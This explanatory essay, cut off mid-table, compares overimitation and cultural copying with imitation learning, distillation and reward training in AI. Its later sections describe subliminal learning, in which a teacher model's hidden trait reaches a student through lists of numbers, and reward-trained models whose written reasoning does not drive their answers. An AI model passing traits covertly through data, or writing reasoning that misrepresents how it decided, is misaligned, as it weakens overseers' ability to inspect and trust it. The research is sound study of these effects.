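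Researchers now disagree mainly about whether cumulative culture needs this kind of reasoning or merely benefits from it. Derex (2026), in *Cumulative Culture*, calls this an open question. Proponents of the technical-reasoning view suspect that even copying involves reasoning. *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach*, a brain-imaging study, supports this by finding that people use brain areas linked to technical reasoning while they watch somebody make a tool. But people can reason while they watch and still reach the wrong conclusion, and the brain activity doesn't show that they needed to reason in order to learn.

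Derex and Boyd reply that nobody has time to work out alone everything needed to survive in the Arctic. A clever person might be able to work out how to build an Inuit kayak from driftwood and sealskin, but they would also need warm clothes, harpoons and much else. This is a good argument for learning from others, but it doesn't show how much a learner has to understand about a kayak to build one well.

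They also point out that people can learn too much about laboratory objects by looking at them. The wheel is relatively easy to reason about because all four weights are visible, whereas someone looking at cassava bread can't see how long the pulp rested. Reasoning from the finished product should therefore work less well for many traditional techniques than for the wheel.

But the wheel is also easy to improve without any reasoning, because people see their results in half a minute. People can copy what works only if they can tell what works. If the students had needed to wait 20 years to learn how fast their wheels had gone, they would have struggled to know which wheels to copy. The Tukanoans could therefore have refined the taste of their bread much as the students refined the wheel, but they would have found it far harder to reduce the risk of slow poisoning this way.

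## When does copying pay better than learning the reason?

Copying tends to work better than learning the reason when the world changes slowly and the reason is hard to learn. Copying a step that is probably useless can also be worthwhile if leaving it out might be disastrous. Simple arithmetic shows how sure a learner should be before dropping a step, and how stable the world has to be for copying to be the better choice.

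### How sure should you be before dropping a step?

Suppose a cook has inherited a recipe with a puzzling step that takes her an amount *c* of time and effort. The step is useless with probability *q*. Otherwise, leaving it out causes a loss of *L*.

If she keeps the step, she pays *c* for certain. If she drops it, she has a 1 − *q* chance of losing *L*, so dropping it pays only if

(1 − q)L < c

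With *c* = 1 and *L* = 100, she should drop the step only if she is more than 99% sure that it is useless. If she is 95% sure, dropping it saves her 1 but loses her 5 on average, so she should keep it even though it probably does nothing. If the step is more laborious, with *c* = 25, she needs to be only more than 75% sure.

*Individuals Who Believe in the Paranormal Expose Themselves to Biased Information* similarly argues that seeing a cause where there is none is often less harmful than missing a real one. Someone who mistakes a branch for a snake wastes a little energy running away, but the opposite mistake may be fatal.

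The calculation leaves out the chance that the step is harmful. If the cook thinks the step has a 1% chance of preventing a loss of 100 and a 1% chance of causing one, the two cancel out, and she should drop it to save the effort. Some inherited practices do cause harm, as the Fore funeral meals did by spreading kuru. A learner therefore needs some reason to think that inherited steps help more often than they hurt.

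The calculation also assumes that the copier is unsure whether a step matters, so it explains only some overimitation. Tapping a jar lid takes almost no effort, so a boy who has the slightest doubt that the taps are useless might sensibly copy them. But if he is certain that they do nothing, he must have some other reason for tapping.

### Why doesn't experience settle it?

The cook could try leaving the step out for a while. Suppose she is 90% sure it is useless, and assumes that if it were needed, each month without it would have a 50% chance of making somebody ill. After four months without illness, she would be just over 99% sure the step is useless, and would drop it for good.

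That is good reasoning if the harm would show up within months. If the harm takes 20 years to show up, as with slow cyanide poisoning from cassava, four healthy months are no evidence. She should still be 90% sure, but she cannot know that her test was worthless.

Copying can also keep a useless habit going where experience might have ended it. In the experiment reported in *Behavior and illusions*, superstitious behaviour faded or didn't last among people who learned alone, but exposure to other people helped maintain it. The sessions were fairly short, so we can't tell how long the copied behaviour would have lasted.

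### What if the world changes?

So far, we have assumed that the step works either for everyone or for no one. Now suppose the world changes between generations with probability *v*, and that learning the reason for a procedure lowers the learner's payoff by *k*.

A copied procedure yields a benefit of 1 if the world hasn't changed and 0 if it has, so its average benefit is 1 − *v*, where *v* is the probability of change. Someone who knows the reason can adapt, so they get 1 − *k* either way, where *k* is the effort of learning it. Copying is therefore better on average when *v* is less than *k*. If *k* is 0.3 and the world changes in one generation out of ten, copying yields an average of 0.9 and knowing the reason yields 0.7. If the world changes every other generation, copying yields only 0.5, while knowing the reason still yields 0.7.

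The switch from sweet to bitter cassava in parts of Africa may have been a change of this kind, since sun-drying was no longer enough.

This rule assumes that the previous generation was doing the right thing. But if most of them were copying too, their method may already have been out of date. *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (Giuliano and Nunn, 2021) includes this problem in a model based on one the anthropologist Alan Rogers published in 1988.

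In their model, some people copy a random member of the previous generation and others pay to find out the best action for themselves. The right action earns 1 and the wrong one loses 1. After a change, an old action is equally likely to be right or wrong, so on average it earns nothing. If a share *x* of the population copies, the average payoff from copying is

(1 − x)(1 − v) / (1 − x(1 − v))

The table uses the same numbers as before, with *v* = 0.1 and a cost of 0.3 for finding out.

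| Share of people who copy | Payoff from copying | Payoff from finding out |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 74% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.70 |

The first copier does very well, because everyone around her has checked what works. As copying spreads, a copier is more likely to be copying another copier, and the practice is more likely to have changed along the way. The population settles at about 74% copiers, where both strategies do equally well. If *v* is greater than *k*, copying has no advantage even for the first copier, and it dies out.

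When 74% of people copy, everyone earns 0.70 on average, the same as if nobody copied. Copying benefits the individual, but in this model it doesn't raise the group's average earnings, a result researchers call Rogers's paradox. Real people can do better by copying first and investigating only if the result disappoints them, provided they notice in time.

### Do people from unstable climates value tradition less?

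If the model is right, tradition should matter less to people whose ancestors' environment kept changing. Giuliano and Nunn used climate records to estimate how much temperatures had varied across seventy 20-year generations between 500 and 1900, and compared this with how people in 75 countries rated the importance of tradition. Where the ancestral climate had been one standard deviation less stable, people rated tradition about 0.2 points lower on a six-point scale. They also reported that children of immigrants to the United States were less likely to keep up their family's language if their ancestors' climate had been unstable.

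The evidence from individuals is in dispute. Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024) published a replication of the original article under almost the same title, *Understanding cultural persistence and change*. They compared the original article's text with its computer code and counted 26 mistakes. After they corrected the 14 they could, 9 of the 17 main estimates were indistinguishable from zero.

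Giuliano and Nunn (2024) answered an earlier version of this critique in *A Note on “Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change”*. They maintain that their tables are correct and that most of the supposed corrections are different choices about whom to include. For example, the critics leave out Americans without a metropolitan-area code, whom Giuliano and Nunn had kept because they live in rural areas. That seems a reasonable defence, though Giuliano and Nunn accept that some of their estimates for Indigenous Americans weaken considerably without these people.

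The replication didn't re-examine the comparison of 75 countries. That comparison is a weak test of whether copying works better when *v* is less than *k*, because nobody measured how hard it was for people to learn the reasons, and a person can value a tradition while knowing why it works.

### Copying actions and copying goals

A learner can also emulate, copying only another person's goal. The difference between copying actions and copying goals has a parallel in reinforcement learning, where a person, animal or computer program learns from rewards.

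A *model-free* learner keeps a score for each action in each situation, and adjusts the score according to how well things turn out. Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, use a standard version of the rule:

new score = old score + α × (reward + γ × best score available next − old score)

Here α sets how fast the learner adjusts, and γ sets how much later rewards count. A *model-based* learner also learns where each action leads and can use this to plan. A model-free commuter has learned that turning left at the bakery works well. If that road is closed, she has to try other turnings. A model-based commuter can work out a new route from her mental map, though the map takes more effort to learn and use.

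*Computational principles underlying the evolution of cultural learning mechanisms* (Roberts-Gaal and Cushman, 2023) compares copying a procedure to model-free learning and copying a goal to model-based learning. A baker's apprentice who has memorised a recipe can start baking right away. One who knows what the loaf should be like and roughly how the process works can also adjust the baking time at high altitude.

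The parallel is imperfect, because a model-free learner eventually responds to bad results. Someone who copies a procedure and never checks it is less flexible.

Roberts-Gaal and Cushman added goal-copiers to Giuliano and Nunn's model and simulated a population of 120. Changes in the simulated environment altered which action produced which outcome, but not which outcome was valuable. Goal-copiers could therefore cope when the environment had changed since the previous generation, though they incurred a penalty for learning how the world worked.

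When the world changed often, action-copiers almost disappeared. But goal-copiers became more common as the world became less stable, if copying a goal took less effort than finding everything out alone. With few action-copiers left, goal-copiers were more likely to learn from someone who had found out what was worth pursuing.

Goal-copiers still depend on such people, because copying the wrong goal doesn't help. They would also do badly if the value of the outcomes changed. An apprentice who has learned to aim for a sour loaf can adapt to a new oven, but not to customers who no longer like sour bread, unless he finds out that their tastes have changed.

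Knowing how the world works can also help a learner who starts by copying actions. Keßler and colleagues simulated learners looking for rewards on a grid with walls. An expert was present for the first ten rounds and absent for the next ten, and some learners tended to follow it. After the expert left, the model-free followers did worse than model-free learners who had never had an expert, even if nothing else had changed. The model-based followers kept improving because they could use what they had learned about the grid to make new plans.

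However, the model-free followers had an extra disadvantage in the simulation, because they judged their distance from the expert as if the walls weren't there, while the model-based followers used their own map. Other model-free learners did very well after the expert left. They had raised their score for each move the expert made in each place, so they could choose their moves without the expert. The model-free followers' collapse is therefore evidence against relying on a guide, but not against copying actions in general.

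### Fishing advice in stable and changing worlds

Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman (2025), in *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning*, tested whether people pass on procedures in a stable world and goals in a changing one. They recruited 1,110 people online and excluded 17 who failed an attention check. The remaining 1,093 formed 12 groups of six generations, with about 15 people in each generation. Participants chose a bait 12 times, saw which fish they caught, and could then edit the advice they had received before it went to the next generation.

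Each bait caught one kind of fish 90% of the time and another kind 10% of the time. These odds stayed the same throughout in half the groups, while in the other half the baits swapped fish between every generation. One kind of fish was always worth more than the other, but participants couldn't tell which bait to choose from the prices they saw.

The first generation received advice naming either the best bait or the best fish. After that, the researchers made advice more likely to survive if the person who left it had chosen good baits. They didn't tell participants about this selection or that the baits might change, so any difference between the two kinds of world couldn't come from people deliberately tailoring their advice to a changing world.

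These were the shares of messages in the final generation that named a bait or a fish. Many named both.

| | Named a bait | Named a fish |
|---|---|---|
| Stable world | 95.5% | 23.6% |
| Changing world | 79.8% | 78.7% |

As the researchers had predicted, people in changing worlds were much more likely to name the fish and somewhat less likely to name a bait. However, most messages in changing worlds included the bait, though the researchers had expected most to leave it out.

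The researchers found that 68% of these bait messages explained what a bait did and didn't just recommend it. One participant wrote that "Zigu seems to consistently catch Addish fish in my experience". That was true for the only set of baits the participant had seen, but it was wrong for the next generation.

Roberts-Gaal and colleagues had also predicted that every group would get better at choosing baits. In stable worlds, the odds of choosing the right one rose by about 8% per generation. In changing worlds there was no clear improvement, perhaps because so much of the advice was out of date. But the estimates for the two kinds of world overlap considerably, so the experiment is only weak evidence that groups in stable worlds improved faster.

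The experiment supports the idea that people in changing worlds do better to pass on goals, but a goal isn't a reason. Participants who were told to aim for Addish weren't told why it was valuable and had no way to find out. They took the goal on trust, just as people in stable worlds took the bait. The messages about which bait caught which fish came closer to giving reasons, but they went out of date.

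Learning a reason therefore helps only if the reason stays true longer than the procedure does. The changing world in this experiment was also extreme. The baits swapped every time, so an inherited recommendation was worse than a random guess, whereas most traditions go out of date more gradually.

### A tournament for copiers

In the models so far, people either find the right action or don't, and nobody improves on it. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (Miu, Rendell and colleagues, 2024) reports a computer tournament in which improvement was possible. The tournament offered €25,000 in prize money for submitted strategies and received 51 entries by its February 2012 deadline.

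Each simulated population had 100 members, who lived for about 50 rounds on average. There were 100 possible behaviours, most with low payoffs and a few with high ones, and the payoffs could change. In each round, a strategy chose one of four moves:

- **Innovate:** learn a new behaviour at random.
- **Observe:** copy a behaviour that someone else is using.
- **Refine:** improve a behaviour you already know.
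- **Exploit:** use a behaviour and collect its payoff.

Only the last move produced a payoff, so members got nothing in the rounds they spent learning. Members with higher payoffs had more offspring, who inherited their strategy but not their behaviours. Anyone who copied a refined behaviour got all its improvements. After about ten refinements, a behaviour usually had a higher payoff than the best unrefined one.

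Strategies that spent less time learning generally did better, and copying was the most efficient way to learn. Refining usually didn't benefit the refiner, who gave up income to make an improvement that others could then copy, but everyone was better off in a population where somebody had done it. Miu and colleagues call this the refinement paradox.

The best strategies refined selectively. The winner, *farsightpolymorph*, stopped refining once it estimated that the behaviours around it were already highly refined. Another successful entry refined only in old age, when it had less future payoff to lose.

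Miu and colleagues then tested six of the cleverer refining strategies against a very simple one, which copied a single behaviour and used it for life. The simple strategy did worse when behaviours were mostly unrefined, but when they were highly refined it did better than the others and could take over the population.

Refining a copied behaviour is worthwhile only if the improvement makes up for the rounds spent on it. In a made-up example, a member lives for 50 rounds and spends one of them copying a behaviour with a payoff of 2 per round. If she leaves it alone, she earns 98 over the remaining 49 rounds. If she spends five of those rounds raising the payoff to 7, she earns 308 over the last 44. But if the copied behaviour already has a payoff of 10, and five rounds of work would raise it only to 11, she earns 484 by refining it and 490 by leaving it alone.

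Miu and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why people overimitate. Humans live among highly refined techniques, so almost anything they copy is likely to be good. *How does stochasticity in learning impact the accumulation of knowledge* (Maisonneuve and Lehmann, 2026) reaches a related conclusion with a mathematical model, in which people do better to spend more time learning from others as those others learn more. But the model treats knowledge as a single quantity, which could include reasons as well as procedures.

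The tournament didn't model overimitation directly either. Its behaviours had no separate steps, so there were no useless steps to leave out. Refinement always worked and required no understanding, so the tournament couldn't compare copying a technique with learning the reason for it. The wheel experiments suggest that people can sometimes improve a technique without understanding it better, but this isn't true of every technique.

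Under the rules, a change in the world could also reduce a behaviour's basic payoff but not the gains from refining it, so a highly refined behaviour always stayed valuable. If such a change could wipe out those gains too, copying one behaviour and using it for life would be much riskier.

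## What does a model learn from demonstrations alone?

A model trained only on demonstrations learns what people tended to do in each situation, including any useless steps. It can also learn the wrong cue for a useful action, and a small mistake can leave it in a situation that no demonstrator faced. Engineers now usually also reward leading models for good results. This can remove a useless step, but only if the step lowers the reward.

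### Two ways to train a copier

Suppose engineers film hundreds of people opening jars and want a robot to do the same. In behavioural cloning, they train a model to predict the action an expert took in each situation. The model gives every possible action a probability, and training adjusts it to make the expert's actions as probable as possible. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the standard loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

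loss = −average of log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the model gives to the expert's action *a* in situation *s*. The loss is zero if the model gives probability 1 to everything the expert did. It becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to an action the expert took often.

Engineers use the same loss to fine-tune a language model on written examples. Here the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of one). *RASFT* (2026) points out that this loss weights every token in the expert's answer equally, so the model also learns to imitate redundant parts.

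In distillation, a teacher model takes the expert's place. The student may train only on text the teacher has written, which amounts to cloning the teacher's behaviour. Or it may train on the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, use both methods. A common loss for the second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the teacher's probabilities *T* and the student's probabilities *S*:

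D(T ‖ S) = Σ T(v) log [T(v) / S(v)]

The sum covers every possible token *v*, and the divergence is zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly. (Some methods swap *T* and *S*, which mainly penalises the student for outputs that the teacher considers unlikely.)

### Why the robot taps the lid

Suppose 80% of the people in the recordings tapped the lid before unscrewing it, and nothing visible distinguished the jars they tapped from the others. If the model taps with probability *p*, its average loss on this decision is

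−0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p)

| Chance that the model taps | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3.69 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.93 |

The loss is lowest when *p* is 0.8, so the best-fitting clone taps 80% of the time. The loss doesn't depend on whether the jar opened, so a robot that almost never tapped could open every jar and still have a high loss. If the engineers distilled this clone into a student, the best-fitting student would also tap 80% of the time.

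The robot might tap more often than the people did. If the engineers set it to always take the most probable action, it will tap every lid, which is an extreme form of conformist bias.

Now suppose the engineers let the robot practise. They give it a reward *R* for each open jar and charge it *c* for each step. It always unscrews the lid and sometimes taps it, so its average reward is

R − c(1 + p)

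If each step carries a penalty, the average reward is highest when the robot never taps. If there is no penalty (*c* = 0), the average reward is *R* however often the robot taps, so the reward gives it no reason to keep or drop the habit.

*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) reports the same pattern in language models choosing between a longer and a shorter phrasing. Without a penalty for length, some training runs ended with a model that always chose the shorter form and others with one that never did, depending on the random seed. With any length penalty, every run ended with the shorter form.

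Engineers often add a second penalty to stop a model from straying too far from where it started. If this penalty is β times the KL divergence of the new behaviour from the old, the robot that began by tapping 80% of the time ends up with

p = 0.8e^(−c/β) / (0.8e^(−c/β) + 0.2)

It still taps about 60% of the time when *c* equals β, and about 17% of the time when *c* is three times β. The language models also moved towards the shorter form more gradually when they had such a penalty.

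Reward can remove the tap only if the robot sometimes tries opening a jar without it. A clone that taps 999 times in 1,000 will rarely get the chance to learn that the tap is unnecessary. The reward also has to cover everything the engineers care about. If they rewarded a cooking robot for making cassava bread that made nobody sick that day, and penalized it for taking longer, it would learn to skip the two-day rest, even if the rest protected people from slow poisoning.

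Reward can even create useless steps that nobody demonstrated. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes agents that search for information before answering a question. Without a reward for efficiency, they made many nearly identical searches that did not make their answers more accurate.

### Braking when the brake light is on

A clone can also copy a useful action for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two models trained to drive from recordings of a person. The first model's images include the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The second model's images are the same except that the dashboard is hidden. Both models predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well on the road, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

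This is causal confusion, in which a cloned policy (a rule for choosing actions) relies on a feature that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it. Unlike the tap, which was useless, braking is a useful action, but the policy does it in response to the wrong trigger.

A model can learn the wrong trigger for braking and still fit the recordings very well. Suppose the driver brakes for 20 video frames out of every 200, and the brake light lags one frame behind the brake. A model that brakes whenever the light is on will be wrong in the first frame of braking and the first frame afterwards, but it will match the driver in the other 198 frames, or 99% of the time. When this model drives, it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after the brake is pressed.

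A model that looks for pedestrians might miss a few and so predict the driver's actions less accurately. The model with the dashboard would then have the lower loss, although it is useless on the road. More information makes a clone worse when the clone learns to predict the expert's actions from an easy cue that stops working once the clone is in control.

de Haan and colleagues demonstrated this by adding the player's previous action to the information available in several simple control tasks and video games. In Pong, for example, they displayed it as a number on the screen. The clone that saw the number was better at predicting the expert's moves in new recordings, but it scored lower when it played.

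They also cite an experiment by Wang and others in a realistic driving game. One model received only the current view from above, while the other also received the car's past positions.

| | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the expert (perplexity) | 0.989 | 0.834 |
| Distance driven | 269 | 145 |
| Interventions | 1.30 | 2.94 |
| Collisions | 3.38 | 6.49 |

The number of collisions varied a lot, so the exact ratio isn't reliable, but the model with history did worse on all three measures of driving. An engineer who had tested the models only on more recordings of the expert would have chosen the model with history.

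### How to find the real cause

One way to test whether the brake light causes braking is to switch it on by hand and see whether the driver brakes. de Haan and colleagues automated this kind of intervention. They trained a single network to work with any combination of its inputs hidden, including the combination that hid only the misleading one. They then used two methods to find out which inputs mattered.

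In the first method, the network tried the task with different inputs hidden, and the researchers compared the rewards. On a simulated hopping robot, this worked after tens of attempts, while a rival method that learned by matching the expert's behaviour needed about 1,500. A boy who leaves out the taps and finds that the jar still opens has run a simple version of the same test.

In the second, the researchers found the situations where versions of the network disagreed most, and asked the expert what to do there. This took far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method that asks the expert about situations the learner gets into. But the questions didn't help on the Atari games, perhaps because agreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to a high score.

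Both repairs need something that the original recordings don't contain, either a reward or an expert who answers questions. The tasks were also fairly simple, and the researchers had planted the misleading clue themselves. A real road has many more possible clues, which may be harder to separate.

Distillation doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) tested teacher models trained to ignore misleading correlations. In many cases, their student models relied on those correlations more than the teachers did.

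### Small mistakes in a long task

A clone that rarely makes mistakes on the recordings can still do badly at a long task. If a robot grips a jar slightly off-centre, it may see the jar at an angle that was never in its recordings, because the people demonstrating the task gripped their jars properly. *Physical AI* explains that such unfamiliar views can lead to more mistakes.

Suppose a clone has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and can never recover. Its chance of completing ten steps without a mistake is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90%. For 100 steps, it is only 37%. The average number of steps off course rises from about 0.5 to 37, so a task ten times as long leads to about 70 times as many steps off course. If the clone could recover after each mistake, the number would be only ten times as high.

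This gives engineers another reason to remove useless steps, even quick ones. If each of the 100 steps had a 1% risk of failure and 50 were unnecessary, removing those 50 would raise the chance of success from about 37% to 61%.

Expert demonstrations teach little about how to recover when something goes wrong, because experts seldom need to. An apprentice baker who has seen only perfect loaves doesn't know what to do with dough that hasn't risen. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to let the learner act and then collect examples of the correct behaviour for the situations it gets into. This helps, but it can't cover every unfamiliar situation.

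An easier method is to make small random changes to the recorded situations and pair each altered one with the expert's original action. *Accelerating Visual Policy Learning with Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses this to prepare a robot for a wider range of views. But the altered copies don't show how to get back on course, since each is still paired with the action that suited the original situation.

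### What student models inherit

Studies find that language models distilled from another model, meaning trained on its outputs, pick up both its useful and its wasteful habits. *ReJump* (2025) compared distilled models with the models they started from. The distilled models explored more approaches and checked their work more often, but they also did more needless thinking and forgot more.

A student can copy a teacher's long reasoning without learning when it is worth reasoning at length. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compared the effort that models and people put into different problems. The average correlation was 0.53 before distillation and only 0.34 afterwards. The students also used more tokens for each correct answer. (The first half of the title is a Chinese idiom about a man who tries to copy the elegant walk of the people of Handan and forgets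 how to walk himself.)

*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) gives the clearest example of a copied useless step. Some models can either think in writing before they answer or answer directly. Researchers trained student models on teachers that were thinking, then tested the students with thinking switched off. The students produced a stray marker from the thinking mode, which had no function there, in up to 69.9% of outputs, compared with at most 6.7% when the teacher's thinking had also been off. The original model and one trained by reward never produced it.

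Switching on the teacher's thinking also raised the same students' accuracy by 7.6 to 28.9 percentage points, depending on model size. They had learned the useful habit of thinking in writing, even when they were supposed to answer directly, and they picked up the marker with it. Similarly, a child who learns to open the box also learns to tap it.

### Can a model copy an answer it could have corrected?

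Overimitation in the strict sense requires that the learner could tell the step was useless. The behavioural cloning loss doesn't measure this ability, but researchers can sometimes look for it inside a model. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave language models examples of a classification task, followed by a new item to classify. In some prompts, every example had a wrong label.

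The model GPT-J averaged 65.5% accuracy across 14 tasks when given correct examples and 37.4% when given wrong ones. As the number of wrong examples grew, it more often gave the particular wrong label they suggested. Disabling the later layers of the network raised accuracy with wrong examples to 47.7%. The earlier layers therefore contained information that would have produced better answers, and the later layers partly overrode it.

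This resembles what the children did when they copied an action and then rated it as silly, and it is ambiguous in the same way. The wrong labels were consistent within each prompt, so someone who saw vegetables repeatedly labelled "sport" might reasonably conclude that this was the rule. The researchers counted following that rule as an error, but a user who had deliberately changed the labels would want the model to follow it.

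### Do useless steps last?

Researchers could test whether a copied step outlasts its usefulness by training a model on demonstrations in which the step works, then changing the task so that it doesn't. A model trained only on the old demonstrations should keep the step, because nothing in its training has changed. If the model is then trained further by reward, whether it keeps the step should depend on whether the step lowers the reward.

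The closest evidence comes from models trained by reward to write out their reasoning. The forum post *Vestigial reasoning in RL* describes a model that approved or rejected loan applications and earned rewards for following a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians. After training, the model followed the rule 99.5% of the time when it wrote its reasoning first. When the experimenter made it answer immediately, it still followed the rule 73.6% or 81.3% of the time, depending on the instructions.

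The model therefore didn't need the written reasoning for most of its decisions, though it may once have helped. Accuracy may have dropped because the reasoning still helped with some applications, or because the model had never practised answering immediately. The post suggests that a penalty for length would probably remove the useless text.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this more widely by cutting a model's reasoning short at different points and measuring how much its answer changed. If the answer is the same after the first few words of reasoning as after all of it, the rest did little to produce the answer.

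Researchers trained a small model by reward on 40 kinds of puzzle. On 19 of them, the answer came to depend less on the reasoning, and on 18 the dependence was close to zero by the end of training. On tasks where the answer depended little on the reasoning, a model trained to answer directly did about as well. The reward covered only the final answer, so, as with the tap when *c* is zero, it did not push the model to drop text it didn't use.

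But training with reward sometimes makes a model's answers depend more on its reasoning. It did so reliably on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points.

One researcher told Quanta Magazine (*Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, 2026) that written reasoning improves models' results, but that much of the text isn't useful and can be removed.

### A love of cats in a list of numbers

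Students can also pick up traits that nobody can see in the training data. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers.
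3. They train a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often says "cat", but how often depends heavily on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 lists. A student whose weights could all change freely chose cats 3% of the time, while one trained with the smallest possible adapter, which restricts how the weights can change, chose them 87% of the time.

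Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect was an artefact of such adapters and was strongest at medium sizes, but Feng and colleagues found that it weakened steadily with size once they tuned the learning rate for each adapter. Tang and colleagues also produced the effect without an adapter, so it isn't only an artefact of them. It can be fragile, though. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student named wolves 50.4% of the time under the system prompt used in training and 12.9% of the time with an empty one.

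The effect is much stronger when teacher and student start as the same model. Tang and colleagues trained many small students and counted how many favoured the target animal more than any comparison student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
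| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

Other experiments found no transfer between different models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested preferences for three animals in both directions between two model families, and none transferred. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student got better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to ordinary requests. In the stronger of two setups, it reached 59.8% accuracy, while a control student stayed at 26.6%. A student from another model family scored 9.5%, almost the same as its own control.

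Cloud and colleagues' explanation is that a shared starting point makes the two models change in similar ways. In simplified form, suppose the teacher's weights have moved by a small amount *d*. Its outputs on a list of numbers then change by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student starts from the same weights and trains to reduce its squared error, its first step is in the direction *JᵀJd*. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

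dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|²

This can't be negative, so the student's first small step never moves it away from the teacher. Matching the numbers can therefore also change what the student writes about animals. A student with different weights has a different *J*, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

Copying a tap differs from subliminal learning because the tap is in the recordings. A clone of any design can learn it, and engineers can remove it by editing the recordings. In subliminal learning, the data contains no mention of cats to remove. A boy who copied lists of numbers from an aunt who loved cats would have no reason to start loving them too.

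The lists do carry some statistical trace of the teacher, though. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies, 40–92% of the effect remained in one family of models, but only 5–36% in another.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found that the student inherited mostly the concept of cats, and that it made little difference whether the teacher loved or hated them. So it may also be wrong to say that the student inherits a preference.

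### Can an imitator invent anything?

In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) argued that language models were good at imitation but poor at innovation. They called the models "efficient imitation engines" and compared them to writing, print and libraries, which also pass on what people already know.

Researchers asked children, adults and several language models how to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve. The choices included a coffee lid, which people associate with a sleeve but wouldn't help, and a plant pot, which would. Across such problems, children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85% of the time and adults 96%. The models did much worse and tended to choose objects like the lid, though they were nearly as good as people at identifying which objects usually go together.

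The test was reasonable for the models of 2023, and the paper's title ended with "(yet)". But the general claim that language models can't innovate is now false. In December 2023, Nature published a result from FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model wrote programs and an automatic checker scored them. One program built a cap set (a collection of grid points with no three in a line) larger than any previously known in eight dimensions. The model couldn't have copied it from a demonstration, because nobody had found one that large.

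Yu and colleagues describe training by reward on problems with checkable answers as a standard part of building language models. A model trained this way tries many solutions and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, including methods that no demonstrator used. So innovation by a language model doesn't show that imitation alone is enough. To test that, researchers would have to compare models that differed only in whether they had training by reward.

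Trial and reward suits mathematics particularly well because a computer can check a formal proof quickly. In that respect, mathematics is more like the wheel experiment than cassava processing.

Demonstrations are useful even when engineers can define a reward. A model that never succeeds by chance gets no reward to learn from, and a demonstration can give it a starting point. *Physical AI* reports that robots trained on recorded human demonstrations solved some tasks that reward-trained robots in the same comparison could not.

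## Does training on reasons as well as actions help?

Training a model on reasons as well as actions usually helps, though not always because the model has learned the reasons. Models have become better at maths by copying reasoning full of wrong numbers, and better at mazes by copying searches of different mazes. Explaining why an action is right seems to help models in situations unlike the training examples, but few experiments have isolated the effect of the explanations.

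Suppose the aunt teaches her nephew to make seven jars of jam from a recipe for four. She could write out the steps she used to calculate the sugar. She could tell him the purpose of scalding the jars, which is to kill mould and bacteria. Or she could explain the principle behind her rule about scalding jars, which is that nothing dirty should touch food that has to keep for months. From that principle, he could work out that he should also wash the ladle, which the rule doesn't mention.

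Each of these additions also makes the lesson longer. If the boy does better, he may have grasped the reason, or he may have benefited from more teaching. Experiments on models have the same problem, because a demonstration with an explanation contains more text than one without. A fair comparison should at least use the same number of demonstrations, and ideally the same amount of text.

### Does the reasoning have to be right?

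A reasoning trace is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. In 2023, Hsieh and others reported that small models trained on a larger model's explanations could outperform larger models while using less training data.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested which features of a reasoning trace a student model needs to learn from it. They collected 4,618 traces in which a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, solved a hard maths problem correctly. The traces were long, with dead ends, checks and changes of approach. They trained an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on these traces or on damaged versions of them.

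| Training traces | Average score on four maths tests |
|---|---|
| None (the student before training) | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Ending in a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% |
| All digits random | 2.7% |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final solution | 49.5% |
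| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

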